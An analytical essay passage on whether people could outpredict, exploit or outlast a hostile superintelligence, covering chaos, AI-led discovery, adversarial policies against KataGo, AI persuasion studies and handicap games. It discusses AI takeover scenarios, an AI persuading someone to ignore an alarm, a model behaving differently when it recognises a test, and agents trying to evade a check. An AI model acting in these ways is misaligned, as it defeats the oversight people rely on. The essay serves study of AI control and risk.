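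Jeffrey Heninger's *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball* (AI Impacts, 2023) applies this to a simplified pinball table with no friction, where a ball bounces between three round disks, each with a radius of 2 cm and at least 5 cm from the next. Two balls on slightly different paths hit a disk's curved edge at slightly different angles, so they leave in different directions and are further apart when they reach the next disk. With these measurements, the gap grows at least fivefold with every bounce, so L is ln(5), or about 1.6 per bounce.

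Suppose the player knows where the ball is to within the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres. After 12 bounces the error is 5¹² times larger, or 2.4 cm, which is enough to turn a direct hit on a disk into a miss. The formula gives these limits for a tolerance of 2 cm:

| Error at the start | Bounces before the error reaches 2 cm |
|---|---|
| 1 mm | 1.9 |
| 0.1 mm | 3.3 |
| 0.001 mm | 6.2 |
| 0.0000001 mm (an atom) | 11.9 |

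Measuring the ball's position to the width of an atom instead of a tenth of a millimetre is a millionfold improvement in precision, but it makes the forecast less than four times as long. Quantum mechanics then prevents further improvement, because measuring the position more exactly makes the ball's velocity less certain. Heninger thinks a superintelligence with better cameras and machining might beat people at predicting the ball after eight bounces, but neither could predict much past twelve.

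Heninger and Johnson (2023), in *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, use the same kind of limit to question the assumption that a superintelligence could vastly outperform people at nearly everything. But it's possible to win despite a real limit on prediction. Heninger points out that professional pinball players avoid the disks where they can. They catch the ball on a flipper and send it up a ramp that returns it to them. A commenter on the paper's LessWrong version similarly argues that a good planner would choose plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable.

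Control can also take the place of prediction. If a player could measure the ball to a tenth of a millimetre and nudge it after every bounce, the error would grow to only half a millimetre before the next correction, and the player could keep correcting it indefinitely. *Chaos Alone Is No Bar to Superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, a chaotic device that stays upright if its support vibrates fast enough. The essay also objects that arguments from chaos would apply equally to people, who still carry out plans. How much better reasoning could achieve depends on how much predictable structure people have left undiscovered, and nobody has shown that only a little remains.

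In a war, an AI probably couldn't foresee events many months ahead, and neither could its human opponents. Intelligence would then matter somewhat less, but quick reactions would matter more, which would put the humans at a disadvantage. They could make some decisions by tossing a coin, and the AI couldn't predict the result any better than they could, but it could still prepare for both outcomes.

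### What AI has discovered so far

Progress by reasoning alone is easiest in mathematics. In 2026, an AI model disproved the Jacobian Conjecture, the claim that polynomial maps with a certain property always have a polynomial inverse. One counterexample is enough to refute it, and a computer can check a candidate without any new evidence from the world. Mathematicians and AI models do experiment by trying examples, but each trial takes only as long as a calculation. Mathematical skill doesn't bring much power directly, though it might if it led to a way of breaking widely used encryption.

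AI research is less straightforward because its experiments compete for scarce computing power. Interviewers for Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) asked five researchers at leading AI companies to imagine replacing each employee with 30 digital copies that thought 30 times as fast, which would provide 900 times as much thinking. The interviews suggested that the shortage of computing power would probably hold progress back, but that AI could learn significantly more from the same amount by designing better experiments. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* argues that there is a good chance the shortage wouldn't slow runaway software improvement until its late stages. Both views rely on judgment about a situation that nobody has observed.

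The most argued-over example comes from biology. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that its model Claude had found a new family of enzymes in viruses that attack bacteria. The technical report, *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, describes the work. The researchers asked Claude to search a database of 1.9 billion groups of similar proteins for interesting examples of reverse transcriptase, an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Ordinary search programs find only the features their designers specify in advance, but one agent noticed an unusual pattern of repeated DNA next to the gene for an odd-looking enzyme, which nobody had told it to look for. The find attracted attention because CRISPR also has repeats.

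According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, 950 agents spent 21 hours on the search, picked out 3,500 enzymes and narrowed them down to 20. Anthropic said that comparable work could take an experienced scientist weeks to months. If all the agents ran throughout, they did about 20,000 hours of work on an enormous collection of data. The search's success is evidence that AI can find what people have overlooked in a large amount of data, which is different from deducing a lot from little evidence.

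A few days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre of the University of Copenhagen said his unpublished research described essentially the same finding. According to The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал*, he says he first found the enzymes in 2022, and his group analysed the same data from a 2022 experiment that Claude had supposedly found for itself. He had also uploaded drafts of his dissertation to Claude. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that it hadn't trained Claude on users' conversations, and that its biologists couldn't access them.

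Mestre told CNN that he couldn't show that Anthropic had taken his work. He thought it more likely that the search had relied on more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, noted that four of the report's six authors were senior experts in the field. If these doubts are justified, the case is much weaker evidence of what Claude can do without expert help. But in both accounts, the pattern was already in existing data, so Yudkowsky and Soares are right that old observations can hold answers few people have noticed. Neither Claude nor anyone at Anthropic has established what the enzymes do, and finding out will take laboratory work.

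Anthropic's next project, announced in November, involved more laboratory work. Vaults are hollow particles found in animal and plant cells. Biologists have known about them since 1986 but have not learned what they do. Claude searched 15 billion predicted proteins for relatives of the main vault protein and found candidates in bacteria, archaea and viruses. *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026), published on the Russian site iXBT, reports that Claude then helped choose 44 genes, which researchers put into bacteria. Fifteen of the genes yielded protein that the team could purify, and seven of those proteins formed vault-like particles.

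Seven out of 44 is a decent result for such a speculative search, but it also means that Claude couldn't tell in advance which candidates would work. Claude did help to shorten the experiments. It cut purification from three days to 90 minutes, according to Anthropic, and produced a first structural model in 34 hours, a job that usually takes weeks. But Thomas reports in *Des chercheurs ont utilisé Claude pour cartographier une structure cellulaire en 3D* that a procedure Claude proposed set the project back by two weeks, about as much time as five of the faster purifications would save. According to Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026), Leonard Rome, who discovered vaults and recently joined the project as an adviser, said it was hard to tell how much credit belonged to Claude and how much to the company's money.

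Needing many trials matters less when they can all happen at once. In Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design*, two models designed proteins to stick to 15 targets, with little human help after the first instructions. More than 20% of the designs worked overall, but the rate for a single target ranged from 0% to 90%. If each design has an independent 20% chance of working, 11 designs give a better than 90% chance of at least one success, and a laboratory can test all 11 in the same round. A project's length depends mostly on how many rounds must happen one after another. If every design for a target failed, an AI would need to learn from the failures and try again. Most of the targets were also common benchmarks that scientists had studied extensively, so this was another task with plenty of earlier evidence behind it.

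Drug development needs many rounds of testing. Infobae's *Anthropic entra a la medicina* (2026) describes Mithril Medicine, a one-person company that used Claude to coordinate 11 outside laboratories before Anthropic bought it. Claude summarised a 341-page production report in less than eight minutes, but the company's leading treatment for a muscle disease took almost 18 months to reach a first demonstration in mice, which may well be fast for a drug programme. Seven treated mice had nearly twice the grip strength of four untreated ones, but the researchers hadn't assigned the treatment at random and had tested the two groups months apart. Better analysis can't fully correct for these weaknesses, and the obvious remedy is to test more mice.

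### How much better could a forecast be?

Forecasting lies between mathematics and biology, because the forecaster needs no laboratory but must work with whatever information exists. Contests often use the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where 1 means the event happened and 0 means it didn't. A lower score is better. If the true chance of an event, given all the available evidence, is p and someone forecasts f, the expected score is

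p(1 − p) + (f − p)²

For an event with a 70% chance, a perfect reasoner would forecast 70% and expect a Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. A person who forecast 60% would expect 0.22. Better reasoning can remove only that 0.01 difference, so even a superintelligence might win a forecasting contest by only a small margin. The margin would be larger on questions where people were badly wrong or had missed important evidence.

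Predicting the near future slightly more accurately than its rivals could still earn an AI a lot of money, even if it couldn't foresee the distant future. If a bet that pays $1 costs 60 cents and has a 70% chance of winning, the expected profit is 10 cents, or 17% of the stake. An AI that could find thousands of such bets would grow rich, at least until other traders noticed and prices moved.

### Which plans would have to wait?

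An AI with much better reasoning and little new evidence would do best at mathematics, at finding flaws in software it could read or run, and at searching data that people had already collected. Persuasion and fraud require experiments on people, but a message can get a reply within minutes, so the AI could learn quickly. It could design some machines mostly by calculation, if they relied on well-understood principles, though it would still have to wait for someone to build them. New drugs and new particle physics would take much longer, because the missing facts come from experiments on animals and in colliders.

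Kelly's bottleneck therefore gives people real protection against a plan that depends on inventing nanotechnology, like the one in Yudkowsky's story, but hardly any against break-ins and not much against the use of weapons that already exist. Nobody knows how long the nanotechnology would take. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* calls for estimates of how much sooner large numbers of AIs could develop particular technologies, and identifies only one public example. In that study, Damon Binder looked at a simple solar power system and found that an economy with abundant robot labour could double the system in weeks.

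For now, most experiments also need people to carry them out. Yuval Elani, a biochemical engineer at Imperial College London, told CNN that robots aren't close to doing the fiddly, one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct. So an AI that needed new biology experiments would have to give instructions to people, who could stop if they noticed something wrong, though they might not notice. At Mithril, at least three of Claude's mistakes reached external laboratories in emails that people had edited and sent, and two of those mistakes went undetected for more than four days.

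## Could people beat a superhuman system by exploiting a flaw in it?

Even an excellent reasoner makes mistakes, and a weaker opponent may be able to win just by knowing where they happen. The clearest test comes from Go, a board game in which two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround the most territory. A player captures a connected group of opposing stones by filling every empty point next to it.

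Go programs have beaten top professionals since 2016. KataGo, which David Wu released in 2019, is the strongest one that anyone can download. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and its search looks ahead. The positions it examines before each move are called "visits", and more visits make it play better. KataGo learned mostly by playing against itself.

A perfect player would have nothing to exploit. Game theorists define how far a strategy falls short of that:

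exploitability = (best average result any opponent can get against the strategy) − (average result of perfect play against perfect play)

If a win counts as 1, a loss counts as 0 and the players swap colours between games, two perfect players would each average 0.5. A strategy's exploitability is how far its average falls below 0.5 against the best possible opponent, so it lies between 0 and 0.5. Nobody can calculate it exactly for Go, which has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, but any opponent that averages more than 0.5 against a program puts a minimum on its exploitability. No program can play perfectly in a game that large, so KataGo was bound to have weaknesses. Nobody knew whether they were big or whether anyone could find them with reasonable effort.

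### The attack on KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) searched for weaknesses in KataGo by training another program to beat it. They were looking for an adversarial policy, which is a way of playing that beats one particular opponent by provoking its mistakes, without being strong in general. Their program began with random moves and played repeatedly against fixed copies of KataGo, learning only from its own turns. When looking ahead, it could query KataGo's network for a reply to any position, but it had no access to the network's weights. A beginner would lose every game against KataGo at full strength, so the researchers started with early, weak versions and switched to stronger ones as the program's win rate rose.

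The first attack program exploited a loophole in how Go games end. A game stops when both players pass, and the program got KataGo to pass while KataGo was behind under the scoring rules. The program won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, after training that used 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's own. The researchers then gave KataGo a simple rule about when it could pass, and the attack program lost all 1,000 games.

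The researchers repeated the attack on this repaired version and got a program with a much more durable trick. Training that program took just under 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

| Positions KataGo examined per move | Attack program's win rate | Games |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

With 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. The attack program's 97.3% win rate means KataGo's exploitability is at least 0.473, close to the maximum. Examining about 2,400 times as many positions (10 million visits) lowered the attack program's win rate by only 25 points, and a single move at that setting takes over an hour on a high-end home computer. If the decline continued at the same rate, KataGo would have to examine hundreds of times as many positions again to win half its games, but fifty games are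 too few to measure that rate well.

According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's website, the attack program forms a small group of stones and lets KataGo surround it. KataGo's stones then form a ring, which the attack program surrounds from the outside and captures. Wang and colleagues call this the cyclic attack because the ring is a closed cycle of stones. KataGo has many chances to save its stones, and a human amateur would take one of them. But KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning usually stays above 99% for most of the game, then drops sharply, often one move before the capture.

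Apart from this trick, the attack program plays badly. *Human games*, another page on the project's website, records that Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, beat it by 65.5 points in one game and 36.5 in another. The program was at a disadvantage because it planned its moves as though Wang would play like KataGo. The researchers expected it to lose anyway, since an attack that worked on one version of KataGo often failed even on another.

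The results form a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. The attack program beats KataGo, KataGo beats human amateurs, and human amateurs beat the attack program. Researchers had argued that such circles become rarer as players improve, but this one includes a player far above human level. A ranking by general strength would put KataGo first and the attack program last, even though the attack program beats KataGo.

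### Winning without a computer

Kellin Pelrine, another of the researchers, studied the attack program's games and then tried the trick himself, with no computer help during play. He is a strong amateur, roughly equivalent to an international master in chess, according to *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a LessWrong forum post. On the Go server KGS, he won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot available there, which ran a customised KataGo. He also beat it after giving it a nine-stone handicap, a head start large enough for a top human player to beat practically anyone. He beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each examined 100,000 positions a move.

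Pelrine used the trick more successfully against new opponents than the attack program did. The program won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero, which it hadn't trained against, while Pelrine won six out of nine. Nine games aren't many, but it makes sense that a person who understands why a trick works can adapt it more easily than a program that has only learned which moves beat KataGo. Other people have since used the trick against several more Go programs.

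In the one game Pelrine lost on KGS, he still captured the ring, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. Exploiting a flaw changes who wins only if the stronger side loses more than its lead as a result.

A commenter on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* objected that the post's title gave people too much credit, because they were using a strategy that an AI had found with a large amount of computing. The objection is fair, since Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo for years and, as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited either flaw. People needed a machine to find the strategy, but a good player could then learn it just by studying it.

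### Did defences remove the flaw?

In December 2022, Wu changed KataGo's training so that 0.08% of its practice games started from positions in which the cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023, the original attack program won none of its 50 games against the new network, even when KataGo examined only 32 positions a move. Wang and colleagues then trained the attack program further, with about half the computing used in its original training. The retrained program won 47% of 400 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions a move, and 17.5% of 40 games when it examined 100,000.

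In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025) tested this defence and two others on later versions of KataGo. Each defence worked well against the attacks it had been built for, so the researchers trained new attack programs against each defended program.

| Defence | New attack | Visits | Attack's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on known attacks (December 2023 network) | Retrained cyclic attack | 4,096 | 65% |
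| Practice on known attacks (December 2023 network) | "Gift" attack | 512 | 91% |
| Practice on known attacks (May 2024 network) | Retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ninth attack program | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attack program | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Separately trained attack program | 4,096 | 4% |
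| Different kind of network | Retrained cyclic attack | 65,536 | 78% |

Training KataGo on known attacks didn't protect it against slight variations. Retraining the cyclic attack raised its win rate from 0% back to as much as 92%, using 8% as much computing as the defence had. Search still helped KataGo. *Beyond the Board*, an article from the researchers' institute, FAR.AI, gives a win rate of only 27% against the December 2023 network at 65,536 visits. Wu then added positions from the new attacks to KataGo's training, but by May 2024 another attack program was winning 56% of games at that number of visits. The higher win rate may be due to a better attack rather than a worse defence.

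The "gift" attack, which took 6% as much computing as KataGo's training, exploits a different flaw. KataGo needlessly gives away two stones, as if it could then capture one back, but a rule against repeating positions forbids the recapture, and a group of enemy stones that had looked dead survives. KataGo trained with this rule, and its network's input includes a list of the moves the rule forbids.

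For the second defence, Tseng and colleagues alternated between training KataGo and training an attack program for nine rounds. KataGo trained until it could beat the latest attack program, playing 18% of its games against it. The attack program then trained until it could win again or had used up its computing budget. KataGo usually learned to win more than 95% of the time against each attack it had practised on. The ninth attack program still won 42% of its games when KataGo examined 65,536 positions, having used 26% as much computing as the defended KataGo. The separately trained program used less than 5% as much, but it was nearly useless once KataGo examined 4,096 positions. The defence therefore considerably increased the computing needed for an attack. Finding the new attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to beat them.

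The third defence tested whether the flaw comes from convolutional networks, which KataGo and most of its rivals use. These networks process the board by combining information from small neighbourhoods. Wu suggested that such a network might judge whether stones are safe by a local rule that fails for large groups. Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer, a kind of network that can relate distant points directly. They estimate that, with 32,768 visits, it plays at the level of top humans, and it won two of its three games against professionals. It still lost 78% of its games against a retrained cyclic attack, so convolutional networks can't be the whole explanation.

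This last attack took a lot of computing relative to its target. The transformer program had trained for only 563 GPU-days (days of work by one graphics chip), about a quarter of what the original attack program had needed before its retraining. But the attackers already had the attack program and could reuse it.

The researchers now suspect that the cause is self-play, the method all these programs learned by. A commenter on *Beyond the Board* explains that self-play explores normal positions well but rarely produces rings, so the network has too little data to learn them properly. The network may then have many separate flaws involving rings, with any one attack program finding one or two of them.

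Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, had more success with ResTNet, a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. They had the original attack program play 30 games from each of 24 positions that already contained a ring. It won 70% of the games against an ordinary network and 24% against ResTNet. But they didn't train a new attack program against ResTNet, and newly trained attack programs beat every defence in Tseng and colleagues' experiments. ResTNet and the ordinary network had also both learned from human games instead of self-play, so the comparison with KataGo isn't exact.

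Nobody seems to have published a similar test of KataGo in 2026. The newest network that Tseng and colleagues attacked dates from May 2024. By late August 2026 the program had reached version 1.18.1, according to the list of releases beside KataGo's *Finetuned 9x9 Neural Net*, and recent versions support transformers. The Korean professional Shin Jin-seo has since won a match against KataGo, but with a handicap and apparently without exploiting such a flaw. Judging by the record up to 2024, a new attack would probably still find an exploitable flaw, at least when KataGo searches little.

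### What made the exploit possible

Wang and colleagues had several advantages that people fighting a superintelligence might not have:

- an opponent that stayed the same while they attacked it
- unlimited questions to its network
- a huge number of practice games, which cost nothing to lose
- an AI that could look for the flaw
- rules that let the loser do nothing except play Go

The attackers had time because KataGo's network was fixed. When Wu retrained it, changing less than a thousandth of the practice games, the old attack stopped working within five months. A superintelligence that learned from its defeats could respond much faster, perhaps without any retraining, because the defence is simple enough for an experienced player to explain to a novice. People would therefore do best to save such a trick until one success would be decisive. It might then work on many copies of the system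 at once, since copies tend to share their mistakes.

People who have the model's stored weights, as its developer normally would, could question a private copy as many times as they liked. But the system they eventually faced might be different. *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling* (2026) tried 432 versions of an attack on six defended programs, none of which played Go, and compared the most effective 5% against each. The most effective versions differed greatly from program to program, so an attacker had to tune the attack again for each defence. If an AI replaced itself with a new version, the private copy would be a much poorer guide, though Pelrine's wins against Leela Zero suggest that some tricks would still work.

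The practice games are harder to replace. The cyclic attack program trained for 2,223 GPU-days, or about six years on a single GPU, and at the start it lost almost every game. People couldn't learn by losing thousands of real wars. They could practise against a private copy in a simulation, but only if the simulation resembled the real conflict closely enough and the copy behaved there as it would outside. A capable model that recognised the simulation might behave differently.

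People might be able to find a flaw using an AI that was far too limited to threaten them. The attack program that beat KataGo loses to a novice, so a tool for finding flaws doesn't have to be generally capable. This matters in Karnofsky's scenario, where every AI joins forces against people, because people would have no advanced AI to help them. The tool would still have to model the part of the world where the flaw lay well enough to find it, and the attack program learned Go through the same training method that had made KataGo superhuman.

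The rules protected the attackers as well, because KataGo could only place a stone or pass. A hostile superintelligence might try to stop the game, ask someone for advice, block the researchers' access or break into their computers. A lost ring also stays lost when the players count the score, but an AI with a million copies might lose many of them and carry on. Similarly, one bot lost its ring to Pelrine but still won the game. On the other hand, Go gives an attacker very few options each turn, and the real world has far more places where a flaw could exist.

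People are most likely to have these advantages before a conflict, while they still control the model and can test it repeatedly. They would lose most of the advantages once the model was free to change itself and choose which fights to enter. Searching for flaws therefore looks much better as preparation than as a last resort, and it would be most useful for deciding whether to run the system at all.

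### Would a superintelligence have such a flaw?

Yudkowsky and Soares answer "No" to the question *Won't we be able to exploit the AI's critical weakness?* In the online supplement to their book, they call it "Hollywood logic" to suppose that a superintelligence must have some critical flaw, such as a lack of creativity or an inability to understand love. Wang and colleagues conclude from their experiments that better capabilities don't always make a system adequately robust, meaning able to perform well even in the worst case.

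Both can be right about the flaws they have in mind. The cyclic flaw was found through a long automated search, and nobody had guessed it from general ideas about what machines lack. That supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view that people shouldn't count on a convenient human strength to save them. But their "No" is too confident if the question is whether an exploitable weakness could exist. KataGo was far better than any person and still couldn't handle a shape that amateurs easily learn to recognise, which is quite close to the kind of elementary blind spot Yudkowsky and Soares dismiss.

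Tseng and colleagues argue that Go programs should be easy to make robust, because they are far better than any human, their opponents have few legal moves, and they train against an adversary from the start. Image classifiers and language models, which lack most of these advantages, also fail badly on inputs designed to trick them. General AI agents make strange mistakes even when nobody is trying to trick them. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents tried to get around a check that didn't exist.

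This may not carry over to a superintelligence, mainly because KataGo can only play Go. It can't read the papers about its own weakness, notice that an opponent is playing oddly or decide to be more careful. A superintelligence could do all of that. It could also run Wang and colleagues' method on itself and repair the flaws it found. The nine rounds of attack and defence were a small version of this process. They left many flaws for a new attacker to exploit, but Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually make a Go program fully robust.

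Perfect play is even further out of reach in the real world than in Go, so a superintelligence would almost certainly have some flaws. Whether people could exploit them depends partly on who finds them first. The AI would probably search faster and with more computing power, but people might need only one serious flaw, so the AI would have to find nearly all of them.

### People have flaws too

An AI could look for weaknesses to exploit in people in the same way. Persuasion is one of the few areas where researchers have measured how well this might work. *AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run at the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. The experiments included 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

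In the first three, each participant rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation with either a person or an AI, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and nobody told the participants which they were talking to. The AI models included versions of Claude, ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini, and the researchers instructed them to persuade mainly by giving information. A comparison group chatted with an AI about something unrelated, so that the researchers could subtract any change not caused by persuasion.

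| Human persuaders | Change in agreement | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

All 56 debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policy issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000, plus a bonus for each conversation based on how they did against the AI. Later, 43 of them returned for about eight hours of coaching, where they could practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. After that, the gap between the debaters and the AI models in the same experiment shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1. None of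 the people in these conversations had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average.

The AI's advantage came mostly from how much it could write. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived almost instantly, whereas the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and length, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Under those limits, it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of 37, and across all groups, those that made more claims were more persuasive.

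Changing one's mind after hearing new facts is usually sensible, so this is only partly a weakness. But inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and participants could barely tell when a partner was making things up, so, like KataGo with its ring, they had little warning that anything was wrong. The researchers didn't vary the accuracy of the claims experimentally, though, so this doesn't prove that false claims work as well as true ones.

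In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a company that had raised money for it for years. Talking with a canvasser raised the average donation by about 7 pence compared with an unrelated chat, and talking with Claude raised it by about 21 pence.

Most of these effects didn't last. Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months later. Among those who answered, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about donating. The participants were also paid volunteers talking to strangers, with little at stake. Persuading someone to give up a few pence is very different from persuading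 an engineer to hand over a password, and the engineer might well want to check with a colleague first.

An AI would still find several of the conditions for an exploit easier to meet than people would. Human psychology changes slowly. Chatbots already talk with very many people, so an AI could try many approaches, and a failed attempt usually has little consequence. It couldn't rerun the same person's mind from the start, as Wang and colleagues could with KataGo, and people differ from one another much more than copies of a model do. But it wouldn't have to persuade everyone. If it needed someone to rent a server or ignore an alarm, it could keep asking until it found a person who would. That person's action could still stand after most of the persuasion had worn off.

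Limiting the speed and length of an AI's messages might help, since those limits removed its lead over the debaters. But it would still be about as persuasive as a coached champion in each conversation, and it could hold millions of conversations at once.

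## How large a head start makes up for weaker play?

People would have to find a flaw, but they already have a head start, because they own nearly all the world's money, factories and weapons and a new AI would own almost nothing. Chess and Go players even out unequal games by giving the weaker player a similar head start, or handicap. In Go, the weaker player gets extra stones, while in chess the stronger player starts with a piece missing, which is called "odds". Many people have now played superhuman programs with these handicaps, so we can estimate how much material makes up for a given gap in skill.

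### What a gap in rating means

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings, which rise when a player wins and fall when the player loses. If a win counts as 1 point and a draw as half, the weaker player's average result should be

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(gap/400))

where the gap is the difference between the two ratings. With no gap, the expected score is 0.5. A gap of 400 points lowers it to 1/11, or about 0.09.

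*When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, by the pseudonymous blogger titotal, uses ratings from about 2023: 2,853 for Magnus Carlsen, the top human player, and 3,549 for the chess engine Stockfish 14. With a gap of 696 points, Carlsen's expected score per game is 1 / (1 + 10^(696/400)), or just under 2 points from 100 games. Newer engines are probably further ahead, and a gap of 800 would lower that to about 1 point. These figures are rough because engines earn their ratings mainly against other engines. For titotal, who is rated about 1,100, the formula gives roughly 1 point from 1.3 million games.

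A head start worth H rating points reduces the rating gap between the players by H, so the game is even when H equals the gap. In an even game, the weaker side still loses as often as it wins. To expect 99 points from 100 games, it needs a head start worth about 800 rating points more than the gap (400 × log₁₀ 99). Handicap matches usually aim for an even game, but people fighting an AI would want much better odds.

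### Two stones against KataGo

In July 2026, Shin Jin-seo, the world's first-ranked Go player, won two of three games in Seoul against KataGo, the program that had lost many games to the cyclic attack. He started each game with a two-stone handicap in his favor, worth about 18 points of territory. He had five hours for each game, plus 30 seconds a move once that ran out, while KataGo had 20 seconds a move, according to International Business Times' *World No. 1 Shin Jin-seo Beats AI KataGo 2-1* (2026).

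| Date | Winner | Margin | Moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 July | KataGo | Shin resigned | 245 |
| 19 July | Shin | 4.5 points | 290 |
| 21 July | Shin | 11.5 points | 221 |

Shin had planned to avoid fighting and protect his lead. But in the first game, KataGo's second move was an unusual "three-space approach" where human players normally choose one of two familiar moves. Shin told reporters that the move might have been about a one-point mistake, but that it made a month of preparation useless, Son Min-ho reported in the Korea JoongAng Daily. Later Shin tried to split KataGo's stones in two, lost the fight and then lost five stones in a corner. He resigned 28.8 points behind, with almost two hours left on his clock.

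KataGo opened the second game with an intricate standard sequence. Shin followed it for more than 50 moves without an error, which settled a quarter of the board and left less room for complications, according to the Korea JoongAng Daily. Then he abandoned his plan, cut through a large group of KataGo's stones and won the fight, but KataGo still recovered about 14 of the 18 points. The third game was the safest for Shin, who led by an estimated 18.5 points at the start. An AI analysis put his chance of winning at 99% at that point, and it never fell below 95%, The Korea Times (2026) reported.

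Shin had the same two stones in the game he lost, so he wasn't safe even with an estimate of 99% at the start. That estimate presumably applies to games where both sides play about as well as KataGo. A person with the same lead makes more mistakes and has to stay ahead for another couple of hundred moves.

Three games are too few to show how even the match was. A player with a 30% chance in each game would win such a series about one time in five. Shin said he still wasn't confident he would consistently beat KataGo with two stones. He had chosen two because he thought three would give him the advantage, though some analysts had suggested before the match that a human might need six. Park Jung-sang, a professional who commentated on the match, thought even three stones would have been difficult if human players hadn't spent ten years training with AI.

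### Chess without a queen

The blogger titotal needed a queen's head start to beat the chess engine Stockfish reliably. Titotal lost only one game in ten when Stockfish started without its queen, and broke even over four games when it started without its two bishops. When Stockfish was missing only a rook, titotal took about 50 games to get one win.

The method was to avoid big mistakes and trade pieces at every opportunity, because equal trades increase the relative lead of the side with more material. On the usual scale (9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn), titotal started with 39 points to Stockfish's 30, which is 30% more. If both sides then lose all their bishops and knights, the count becomes 27 to 18, or 50% more. A rook is nominally worth only one point less than two bishops, but it starts the game shut in a corner, and until titotal could bring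 it into play, Stockfish was effectively playing an even game.

Stockfish is a poor test of how well a superhuman player can come from behind, because it assumes its opponent will find the best replies. Volunteers who develop another engine, Leela Chess Zero, have built bots for odds games. *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games* (Marcogio9, 2024) describes how they trained a network on games in which Leela started without a knight and faced an engine that imitated strong human play.

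The specialised training seems to have made a large difference. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (2025) compares two matches at knight odds against grandmasters with almost identical ratings. David Navara comfortably beat an ordinary Leela network in March 2024, and Awonder Liang lost to the specialised one that December.

The table gives these and other results, with the human's points first. Some come from two later posts by the Leela Chess Zero project, *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) (Lichess is a chess website). Larry Kaufman, the grandmaster who runs the bots on his home computers, reported the others on a forum, in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025) and in an exchange with Uri Blass, *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (2025).

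| Leela starts without | Human side | Time limit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | David Navara (ordinary network) | Several fast limits | 7–3 |
| Knight | Awonder Liang | Several fast limits | 4.5–9.5 |
| Knight | Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 minutes + 10 seconds a move | 3–15 |
| Knight | Joel Benjamin | 60 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 4.5–3.5 |
| Knight | Fabiano Caruana, then world number 2 | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 0.5–8.5 |
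| Knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz (a few minutes) | 2–14 |
| Rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 4.5–9.5 |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes + 2 seconds a move | 14.5–44.5 |
| Rook | 17 players with an average rating of 2,166 | 90 minutes + 30 seconds a move | 9–22 |
| Queen (human without a knight) | Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes + 1 second a move | 20–14 |
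| Queen | Players rated over 3,000 on Lichess at this speed | 1 minute | 83–363 |

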